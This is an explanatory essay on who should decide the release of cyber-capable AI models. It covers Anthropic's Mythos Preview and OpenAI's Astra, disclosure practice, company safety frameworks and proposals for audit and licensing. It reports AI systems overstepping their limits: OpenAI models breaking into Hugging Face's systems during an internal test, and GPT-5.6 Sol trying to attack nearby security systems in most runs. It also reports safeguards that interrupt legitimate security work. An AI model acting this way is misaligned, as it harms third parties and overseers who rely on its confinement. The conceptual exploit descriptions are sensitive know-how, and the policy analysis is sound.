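# Who should decide whether cyber-capable AI models are released: companies, independent auditors or the public

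## Cyber-capable models and what it means to release one

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 organisations of its own choosing, in a programme named Project Glasswing. Other developers have since held back similar models. Companies, governments and security researchers disagree about who should make such decisions, and part of the disagreement is about what these models can do and what "releasing" one involves.

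Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model is cyber-capable if it can find and exploit software flaws at a level that matters for real systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that one frontier model, Mythos Preview, had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. They included some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest listed was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical infrastructure.

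Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a vulnerability. Earlier models had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested the model on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, named this jump as one of the main reasons for not releasing the model generally.

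The figure of 181 measures how reliably Mythos Preview turns flaws into working attacks, not how many separate ways into Firefox it found. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, the Firefox test had 250 trials and used flaws that the next version of the browser had already fixed. It left out the browser's sandbox, the layer that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and across the tests it used four distinct bugs while Opus 4.6 used one.

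Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and promised a public report within 90 days. Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements that they had requested. Tech Brew reported that Anthropic changed the agreements in May so that partners could share key information more widely. By then, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks had publicly credited the model with finding more flaws than their usual processes would have, according to Quartz (2026).

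Everyone else did not get access, including many organisations with a great deal to defend. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare and communications had been thinly represented in the first group. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. No rule had obliged Anthropic to limit access in this way. Anthropic stated that its safety framework, the rules it publishes on which capabilities call for which safeguards before release, did not require it to withhold the model.

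### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

Computers on the internet exchange data through a protocol called TCP, which numbers the bytes it carries so that the receiver can confirm what has arrived. In 1998 OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver list the ranges it already has, so that the sender resends only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of those gaps. When a confirmation arrived, the code checked that the end of the confirmed range was plausible but did not check the start.

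An attacker could therefore set the start about two billion positions away from any real value. Carlini and colleagues explain that the arithmetic overflowed at that distance, so the code treated the same number as lying both before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crashed the machine. Mythos Preview found this flaw in a search of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The search started from little more than a request to find a security vulnerability.

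The vulnerability is the missing check, and the exploit is the specially built packet that takes advantage of it. This exploit can crash a machine repeatedly but does not let the attacker read files or take control. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, Plura doubts that the crash ever happened in practice.

A patch is a change to the code that removes a vulnerability. This one took three lines. Two discard any confirmation with an implausible start, and the third makes sure the list still has an entry before the code writes to it. The changed file is dated 19 March 2026. The OpenBSD developer bluhm (2026) announced in *OpenBSD Errata* a day later that the fix was available, although the patch file (OpenBSD, 2026) is dated 25 March. A patch protects a system only once it is installed. On the most common types of processor, administrators could run a tool that downloads, checks and installs the fix. On other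 hardware, they had to apply the patch to the source code, rebuild the core of the operating system and install the result.

Anthropic told the public about the flaw only after OpenBSD had fixed it. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, sets a deadline, and publishes once a fix is out or the deadline has passed. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act on the report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 90 days, with 14 more if the maker is progressing towards a fix. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target falls to seven days. After a patch appears, the company generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. With OpenBSD it waited less than three weeks. Its rules allow a shorter wait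 when the details are already public, and a patch to open-source code partly reveals them because anyone can read it.

The procedure is hard to follow when a model produces thousands of findings. Outside security firms check many of them first, partly to remove reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. It cautions that released patches may not be widely installed. Publication has also run late. A few weeks after Anthropic opened its public ledger of findings, the security company VulnCheck counted ten that had passed the 90-day deadline and were still undisclosed.

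### Why the same skill serves defenders and attackers

Repairing a program and breaking into it both begin with finding a flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's skill at this work came from general improvements in code and reasoning, not from specific training, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. If they are right, a developer cannot simply build the defensive ability and leave out the offensive one.

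Even writing exploits has a defensive use. The model found a 17-year-old vulnerability in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system. Anyone reading the code might have assumed that a standard protection would stop an attack. The researchers learned that the protection did not apply only because the model wrote a working exploit, which gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of the server.

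Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the patch shows them where it was. The same researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. Any machine without the patch is open to that kind of attack. Until now, owners who were slow to install patches have had some protection because exploits took so much work to write. Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

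Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare the model with fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes, which worried people at first and are now a routine part of defence. They concede that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers are careless about release. The analogy is reasonable, but the conclusion is a forecast from the company that sells the model.

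A developer can control who uses the model and for which requests. Anthropic sorts cyber requests by how often they have an innocent purpose. Writing a computer worm hardly ever has one, writing an exploit sometimes does, and looking for vulnerabilities usually does. The company monitored these requests from the Glasswing partners but did not block them. In models for the general public, it planned to block worm-writing and similar requests, and to block exploit-writing in many or most cases.

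### The stages of release

Release begins inside the company. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review meant to guard against damage to the company's own systems. Before the announcement, outsiders including government bodies and the research organisations METR and Epoch AI also ran evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In one, an early version completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that no frontier model had completed before and that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and the simulated networks lacked much of the defensive tooling that real ones have.

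Restricted release comes in two forms. In the first, used in Glasswing, only chosen users get the model. In the second, everyone gets the model, but only vetted users get its full cyber abilities. Anthropic took the second approach in June with a public model, Fable 5, and a less restricted one, Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic set the limits cautiously enough that some legitimate security work would also trigger them, and that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned the same kind of release for its Astra model in September, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026).

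A developer can reverse each of these steps because users send requests to the model without having its files. The developer can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off, but users who lose access keep anything the model has already produced for them, including exploits.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the internal settings that shape how it responds. Nobody can recall the copies, so a developer that wants to limit what the model can do has to act before publication. Ding and Anderson explain in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like such models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. They cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who found that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against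 organisations in 14 countries.

### Who decided, April to December 2026

Neither companies nor governments controlled these choices throughout the year.

- **7 April:** Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and picked the recipients. It was in discussions with US officials but presented the decision as its own.
- **2 June:** Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the software industry and the US government. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).
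- **Early June:** President Trump's Executive Order 14409 invited developers to give the government early access. The arrangement is voluntary and carries no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).
- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June, write Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.
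- **26 June:** OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and the administration approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cyber model. Both events appear in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).
- **August:** OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra over security concerns, reported Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.
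- **30 September:** Google kept its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- **6 October:** Anthropic opened a three-tier verification programme to which security teams can apply, and began moving Glasswing members into it.
- **November:** Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on certain offensive AI tools the month before, Ding and Anderson report.
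- **30 November:** Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards, and its chief executive said the delay could grow. The account is in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
- **3 December:** The White House and six companies set dates for carrying out an accord on AI safety, including the hiring of external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

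Companies made most of these decisions, but outsiders can't easily tell how freely they made them. In August the administration finalised its framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

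There are four main answers to who should decide. One is to leave the decision to the company, which knows its model best and can act quickly. Another is to let the company decide but have its claims and safeguards audited by a body it does not control. The security researchers David Lie and Bruce Schneier called for such independent audits after the Mythos announcement, arguing that no private company should make the choice alone. A third is to have the government review models before release, on the ground that the risks fall on national infrastructure. The fourth is to have no gatekeeper. Its supporters can point to Anthropic's estimate in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

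## The case for leaving the decision to the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published the procedure they follow before releasing a model, and the two are broadly similar. The company first writes down its capability thresholds, the abilities that would be dangerous enough to require extra protection. It then tests new models against them, checks whether its safeguards are adequate for the abilities the tests found, and submits the evidence to a named person or committee for approval. Outsiders may help with the testing, but the company decides what happens next at each step.

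### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability, including cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only the goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, partly because such a model could break into OpenAI's own systems.

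OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations. It runs them at the strongest settings, on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It still treats the result as a lower bound. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a safeguards report that lists the ways severe harm could occur and how well each safeguard would prevent it. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

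The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision, with or without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow, under terms that Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, published when OpenAI restructured. The committee has four members, according to Fortune (2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent but not on the board of the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions, not stockholders' financial interests.

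Anthropic's procedure gives fewer people a veto. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by AI systems with extensive access and some autonomy, and one covers the automation of top-level research. None covers cyberattacks, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

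Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Its own experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rival models.

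Since April the trust has also been able to request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes). The chief executive and the officer still made the final decision under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The hardest case for OpenAI's procedure has been Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes several days of tests on it. The night before publication, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would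 test the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI's framework did not yet include a standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had committed to halt further development until it wrote one, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the original commitment as a pause in development once a model reached the threshold.

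OpenAI took a narrower step. It stopped some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Some of those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI put together a fresh set of 20 serious ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this set than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test.

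In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Anthropic's Firefox test did not include that barrier. Astra also combined several vulnerabilities in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. In the same post it said its safeguards were sufficient for release. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the remaining requests, about one in twelve, OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring. It also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards,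 tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

The rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

This is a fairly full account for a company to give before a launch, and OpenAI promised more detail in the model's system card. But all the figures are OpenAI's own, and OpenAI did not say in the post who made the final decision or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Outsiders learned that Astra was Critical two days before the rollout began, which was too little time to test whether the safeguards were good enough.

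### Knowledge, speed and the cost of a mistake

A developer is the first to learn what its model can do. This matters more for cyber skills than for many others because they can emerge from general improvements in code and reasoning, as Carlini and colleagues reported of Mythos Preview. Nobody could have predicted them from a training plan. Outsiders can test only what the company gives them, while the developer can examine the training data, switch off the model's refusals and watch how its own staff use the model for weeks before anyone else sees it.

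Developers also employ many of the people who know how to run such tests. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted in 2023 to the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, said that expertise in red teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses) sat almost exclusively in private AI companies. A Semafor columnist wrote in 2026 that there is much more study and knowledge of AI safety in the private sector.

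Outside bodies may lack computing power as well as staff, though this matters less for some of the work. An evaluator with access to the model could afford a search like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw, but a full assessment would cost more.

The developer knows its model, but it may not know which hospitals or water companies run old software and would take months to patch it, and the first Glasswing group included few such organisations. A company can also supply the evidence while someone else decides, just as drug makers submit trial results to a medicines regulator. A sound decision requires the developer's knowledge, but that alone does not mean the developer should make the decision.

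Speed is a stronger reason to let companies decide when to pause a model than when to release one. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it and had already begun to restrict the work. An outside body would first have had to obtain the model, test it and agree on a view. But a company that needed approval to release a model could still pause one overnight. OpenAI took 27 days from the first announcement to release the model, almost as long as the 30 days for which the US government asks to see the most powerful models before release. Outside review would add to that time if it began only after the company had finished its own. The delay would hurt defenders, who couldn't use the model to find flaws until they had access to it.

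A developer may also lose customers if its model helps attackers break into a hospital. California's SB 53 adds a legal risk by penalising a developer that violates its own published safety plan. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars if an investigation confirmed the allegation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little, since a company chooses its own plan and may change it. Fines of that size are small compared with the usage credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing participants, and are unlikely to determine whether a company releases a model.

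Most of the damage from a bad release would fall on people outside the company. In its 2023 comment, Anthropic also opposed making developers solely liable for harm, arguing that they cannot predict or control every use of a general-purpose model. It wanted businesses that build on the models and their users to share the liability. That position is reasonable, but it weakens the case for company judgement, because a developer that bears less of the liability has less financial reason to protect others from harm.

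The best evidence for leaving the decision to companies is that Anthropic chose not to sell Mythos Preview to the public, although nothing obliged it to hold the model back. In February it had rewritten its framework and dropped an earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. On 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement, it said explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. A less cautious or less wealthy company could have used the same discretion to sell the model to anyone.

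Another argument for leaving the decision to the company is that some information should stay secret. The 2023 comment warned that audits and disclosures could reveal weaknesses to attackers and trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its report on the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Mythos Preview, omits some passages because they could help people misuse the model and others because they are commercially sensitive. The first two omissions that carry a note were made to protect intellectual property. The public can't check whether either kind of omission is justified, but an outside reviewer bound to confidentiality could. Anthropic said it would show the missing text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the omissions were appropriate. The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to keep details from the public, but not from an auditor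 who can keep them confidential.

### Who defends company judgement, and for how long

Neither company argues that its own judgement should decide releases permanently. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Its reason is that developers compete, so if one pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

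OpenAI's framework addresses the same problem by allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. So a careful company's decision depends partly on what less careful rivals do, however good its own judgement is.

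The Semafor columnist comes closer to a defence in principle. He thinks some government secrecy about testing is justified and doubts that any company, nonprofit or public agency can certify a model as safe. But he was defending the government's unpublished testing framework, which he saw as a way to give officials a head start, and he did not argue that companies should decide alone. The research organisation GovAI accepts the present arrangement with reservations. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company would not keep. It also notes that the new Risk Reports still rest largely on self-reporting, and worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

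The companies have asked for outside checks for years. In 2023 Anthropic wanted the government to require external red teaming before advanced models were released and to support technically skilled third-party auditors. Under its proposal, a developer would halt deployment and notify regulators if a model exceeded an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, six days after the Astra rollout began.

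In 2023, Anthropic said good external testing should be available before the government made it compulsory. In February 2026, it wrote that there were still no well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of outside review it wanted for its Risk Reports. Company judgement has therefore remained the stopgap for at least three years. The companies partly control how much longer it lasts, because outside reviewers can't gain experience with frontier models unless developers give them access.

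## The case for independent audit, public disclosure and funded research access

In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, David Lie and Schneier argued that Anthropic should not decide alone who gets a model like Mythos. The essay ran in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail on 14 April 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement. Lie researches computer security at the University of Toronto, and Schneier has written about the subject for more than two decades. Their argument has five premises and a conclusion.

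1. The public has seen only selected successes. Anthropic reported that security contractors and the model agreed on severity in 89% of 198 findings. It did not report how often the model raised false alarms, which are reports of vulnerabilities in code that has none.
2. The company chooses which critical systems get protection first and which have to wait.
3. The company has finite staff, money and expertise, so it will miss things.
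4. When it misses something in the software of a hospital or a power grid, the cost falls on people who never had a say.
5. Other developers will face the same choice. OpenAI had already held back a model of its own, and the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models.

Lie and Schneier conclude that such technology "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators".

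The word "solely" leaves the company a part in the decision. In their last paragraph, the two go further and write that a democratic society should not allow a for-profit corporation to make this choice at all. Their premises support only the milder claim. The weaknesses they describe arise when one company decides alone, and would shrink if outsiders could check the company's claims and challenge its choice of recipients.

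Events since April support the claim that a single company will overlook people who need protection. The first Glasswing group included few power, water or healthcare organisations. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyse the attack because both developers limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

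### Software the model knows least

Lie and Schneier also argue that a model can be weak in a field and still dangerous there. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which for code means popular open-source projects, the major browsers and the Linux kernel. Lie and Schneier consider it sensible that Glasswing gave early access to the largest makers of this kind of software.

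Medical-device firmware, industrial control systems and regional banking software look much less like the training data, so Mythos Preview would probably find few vulnerabilities in them by itself. But an attacker who knows how an infusion pump or a turbine controller works could supply the missing knowledge and use the model for the rest of the reasoning.

If that is right, a developer's own tests can understate the danger. The early version of Mythos Preview that failed on simulated industrial equipment might have done better with a control engineer directing it, and a developer that employs no such engineer would not find out. Lie and Schneier say this is likely but give no test results for it.

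When Schneier (2026) posted the essay on his blog as *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, one reader doubted that attackers in these fields need a frontier model, since the software is already notoriously insecure. If the reader is right, the model would add less to an attack, and specialists defending the software would have many vulnerabilities to find.

### What they do not claim

Lie and Schneier write that Anthropic appears to be trying to act responsibly and that holding the model back is evidence of seriousness. They don't ask for general release. They expect regulation eventually, but only after long consultation, and they want more openness in the meantime.

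A week later, Lie (2026), in *OpEd on Mythos published in the Globe and Mail*, summarised the worry as asymmetry. If only a small group has the model, only that group can use it to defend or attack infrastructure. If the company also withholds key performance details, nobody else can judge the risk.

They call for independent audit, mandatory disclosure of aggregate metrics (summary figures that do not reveal individual flaws), and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. They want countries to coordinate the rules for all three.

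### Better decisions and a right to a say

Critics of letting companies decide often conflate two arguments. The argument from competence is that outsiders would improve the decision, and the argument from legitimacy is that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in the decision even if they don't improve it.

If a company always chose correctly, outsiders could not improve its decisions, so the argument from competence would fail. But patients could still object that nobody had asked them before the company put their hospital at the back of the queue.

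The argument from competence rests on the company's conflict of interest as well as gaps in its knowledge. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* (2026) points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain if people thought the model was brilliant. The article still takes the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined Glasswing. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, passes on a friend's view that outsiders cannot separate real concern from marketing. An older column, *The Risks of Self-Auditing Systems*, quotes two US government computer scientists who said objectivity is the essential difference between an external audit and a self-audit. An external audit would therefore be useful even if Anthropic had been entirely honest, because it would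 give the public a reason to believe the company.

Marcus also argues from legitimacy. He praises Anthropic's restraint but writes that, without government oversight of releases, the public is at the mercy of individual chief executives. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, likewise objects to any safety regime that depends on who happens to run the company.

METR and government bodies tested Mythos before it was announced. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) therefore overstates its complaint when it says that no independent body evaluated the model and nobody notified a regulator in advance. But its complaint about who decided on release still stands, because none of the testers made that decision.

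In October the dispute turned to who writes the rules. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. He quotes a Politico report that the bill would let the government block a release only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and he calls the proposal a bad joke. Congress would still have to pass the bill, so his objection concerns Anthropic's influence over the decision and doesn't show that Anthropic would make it.

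### What each proposal would do

The case for independent audit rests mainly on the argument from competence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It argues that publication alone is not enough, because developers have good reason to keep many details private and interpreting them takes expertise.

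An audit that the company commissions and pays for gives the public no say, however skilled the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards. This would give the public some influence, but only very indirectly.

If companies disclosed aggregate metrics, experts could compare the figures with the company's claims, and people at risk would have the information they need to form a sensible view. But if the figures come out after the release, people can only complain about the decision because it is too late for them to have a say in it.

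Funded access would let specialists in medical devices or control systems examine systems that the company's staff don't know how to examine. It would also protect more people, but without consulting them, since a university researcher with access to the model does not represent the local hospital's patients. Wider access also carries risk. Another reader of Schneier's blog asked what would happen once professors shared the model with their graduate students.

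The three proposals leave open who may stop a release. A company could receive a damning audit, publish it with all the required figures, and still release the model. Lie and Schneier hope that better information will let people decide collectively, but they don't describe how.

Other proposals come closer to an answer. Thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* quotes at length the US congresswoman Lori Trahan, who wants the government to accredit private organisations that would work inside the developers. They would call in federal and state enforcers when a company fell short, so public officials would hold the power to act. In May, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, asked Congress to require third-party audits. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *White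 House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026).

### Workers and watchdogs

Lie and Schneier want to add researchers to the process, while Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, want to add people with no technical role. Scorah and Petras, who run an alliance of AI accountability groups called Back Channel, praise Anthropic for warning others but object that its list included no labour union, civil society group or organisation that holds AI companies to account. They add that many of the companies on the list stand to profit from unchecked AI development.

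They partly blame their own field, which they describe as new, fragmented and short of money. They propose that funders pool their grants, that the groups write a common set of policies for lawmakers, and that workers at AI companies get secure channels to journalists and state attorneys general.

This argument is about legitimacy, so a union's inability to repair an operating system doesn't refute it. Project Glasswing also involved non-technical choices, such as whether a bank or a water company should get the model first. A union of hospital staff could contribute to those choices, because its members know which equipment is old and would have to cope if it failed.

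The case is weaker for general campaign groups. Nobody elected them, and Scorah and Petras do not explain how a group would show that it speaks for the people at risk. They want such groups included in decisions but do not say whether the groups should have a vote.

### The comparison with drugs

Hatheway points out that drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while AI companies face no equivalent. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes how those rules came about.

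In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was toxic. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse it. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required trials to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

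Massengill tested its product, but for the wrong things. A developer that designs its own evaluations can make the same mistake, for example by testing a model on browsers but not on medical devices.

The comparison with drug approval fails in two other ways, because attackers adapt to a model's safeguards and the model itself can change after approval. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer alters the model or the software around it.

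Approval at the point of sale would also come too late to prevent some harms. A drug that stays in the laboratory rarely hurts anyone outside it, but OpenAI's models, one of them not yet released, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among five obstacles to licensing, and partly for this reason proposes requiring developers to get permission before they train a large model.

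### The comparison with aircraft

The same proposal takes most of its design from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The regulator would set the requirements a model must meet before release, the developer would plan an experiment for each one, and the regulator would verify the results.

Aviation also offers a way around the shortage of outside experts, since the regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees do part of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. An AI regulator might well be tempted to do the same.

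Brundage and colleagues include the Boeing 737 MAX among their lessons from other industries. Part of the aircraft's certification was delegated to Boeing's own staff, who were not independent of the company. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and Congress reformed the certification system in 2020. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's models and staff. They would not work for the developer, but they could come under similar pressure if it paid their fees or could end their access.

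Aviation also has an agreed numerical limit on software failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that software for a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. No such limit exists for AI models, so OpenAI had no outside standard for judging Astra's refusal rate.

A regulator could set a limit, but it would mean less than it does in aviation, where engineers can estimate how often a part will fail under foreseeable conditions. An attacker looks for a condition that nobody foresaw and can exploit it repeatedly for as long as it works.

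### Expertise, delay and consent

One objection is that these measures would give power to people who know less than the developers. Hatheway largely agrees that developers know more. By her account, companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She proposes a network of independent institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and funding from government and philanthropy. They would test models before and after release and publish the results. Such a network would take years to build, though METR already does some of this work with early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

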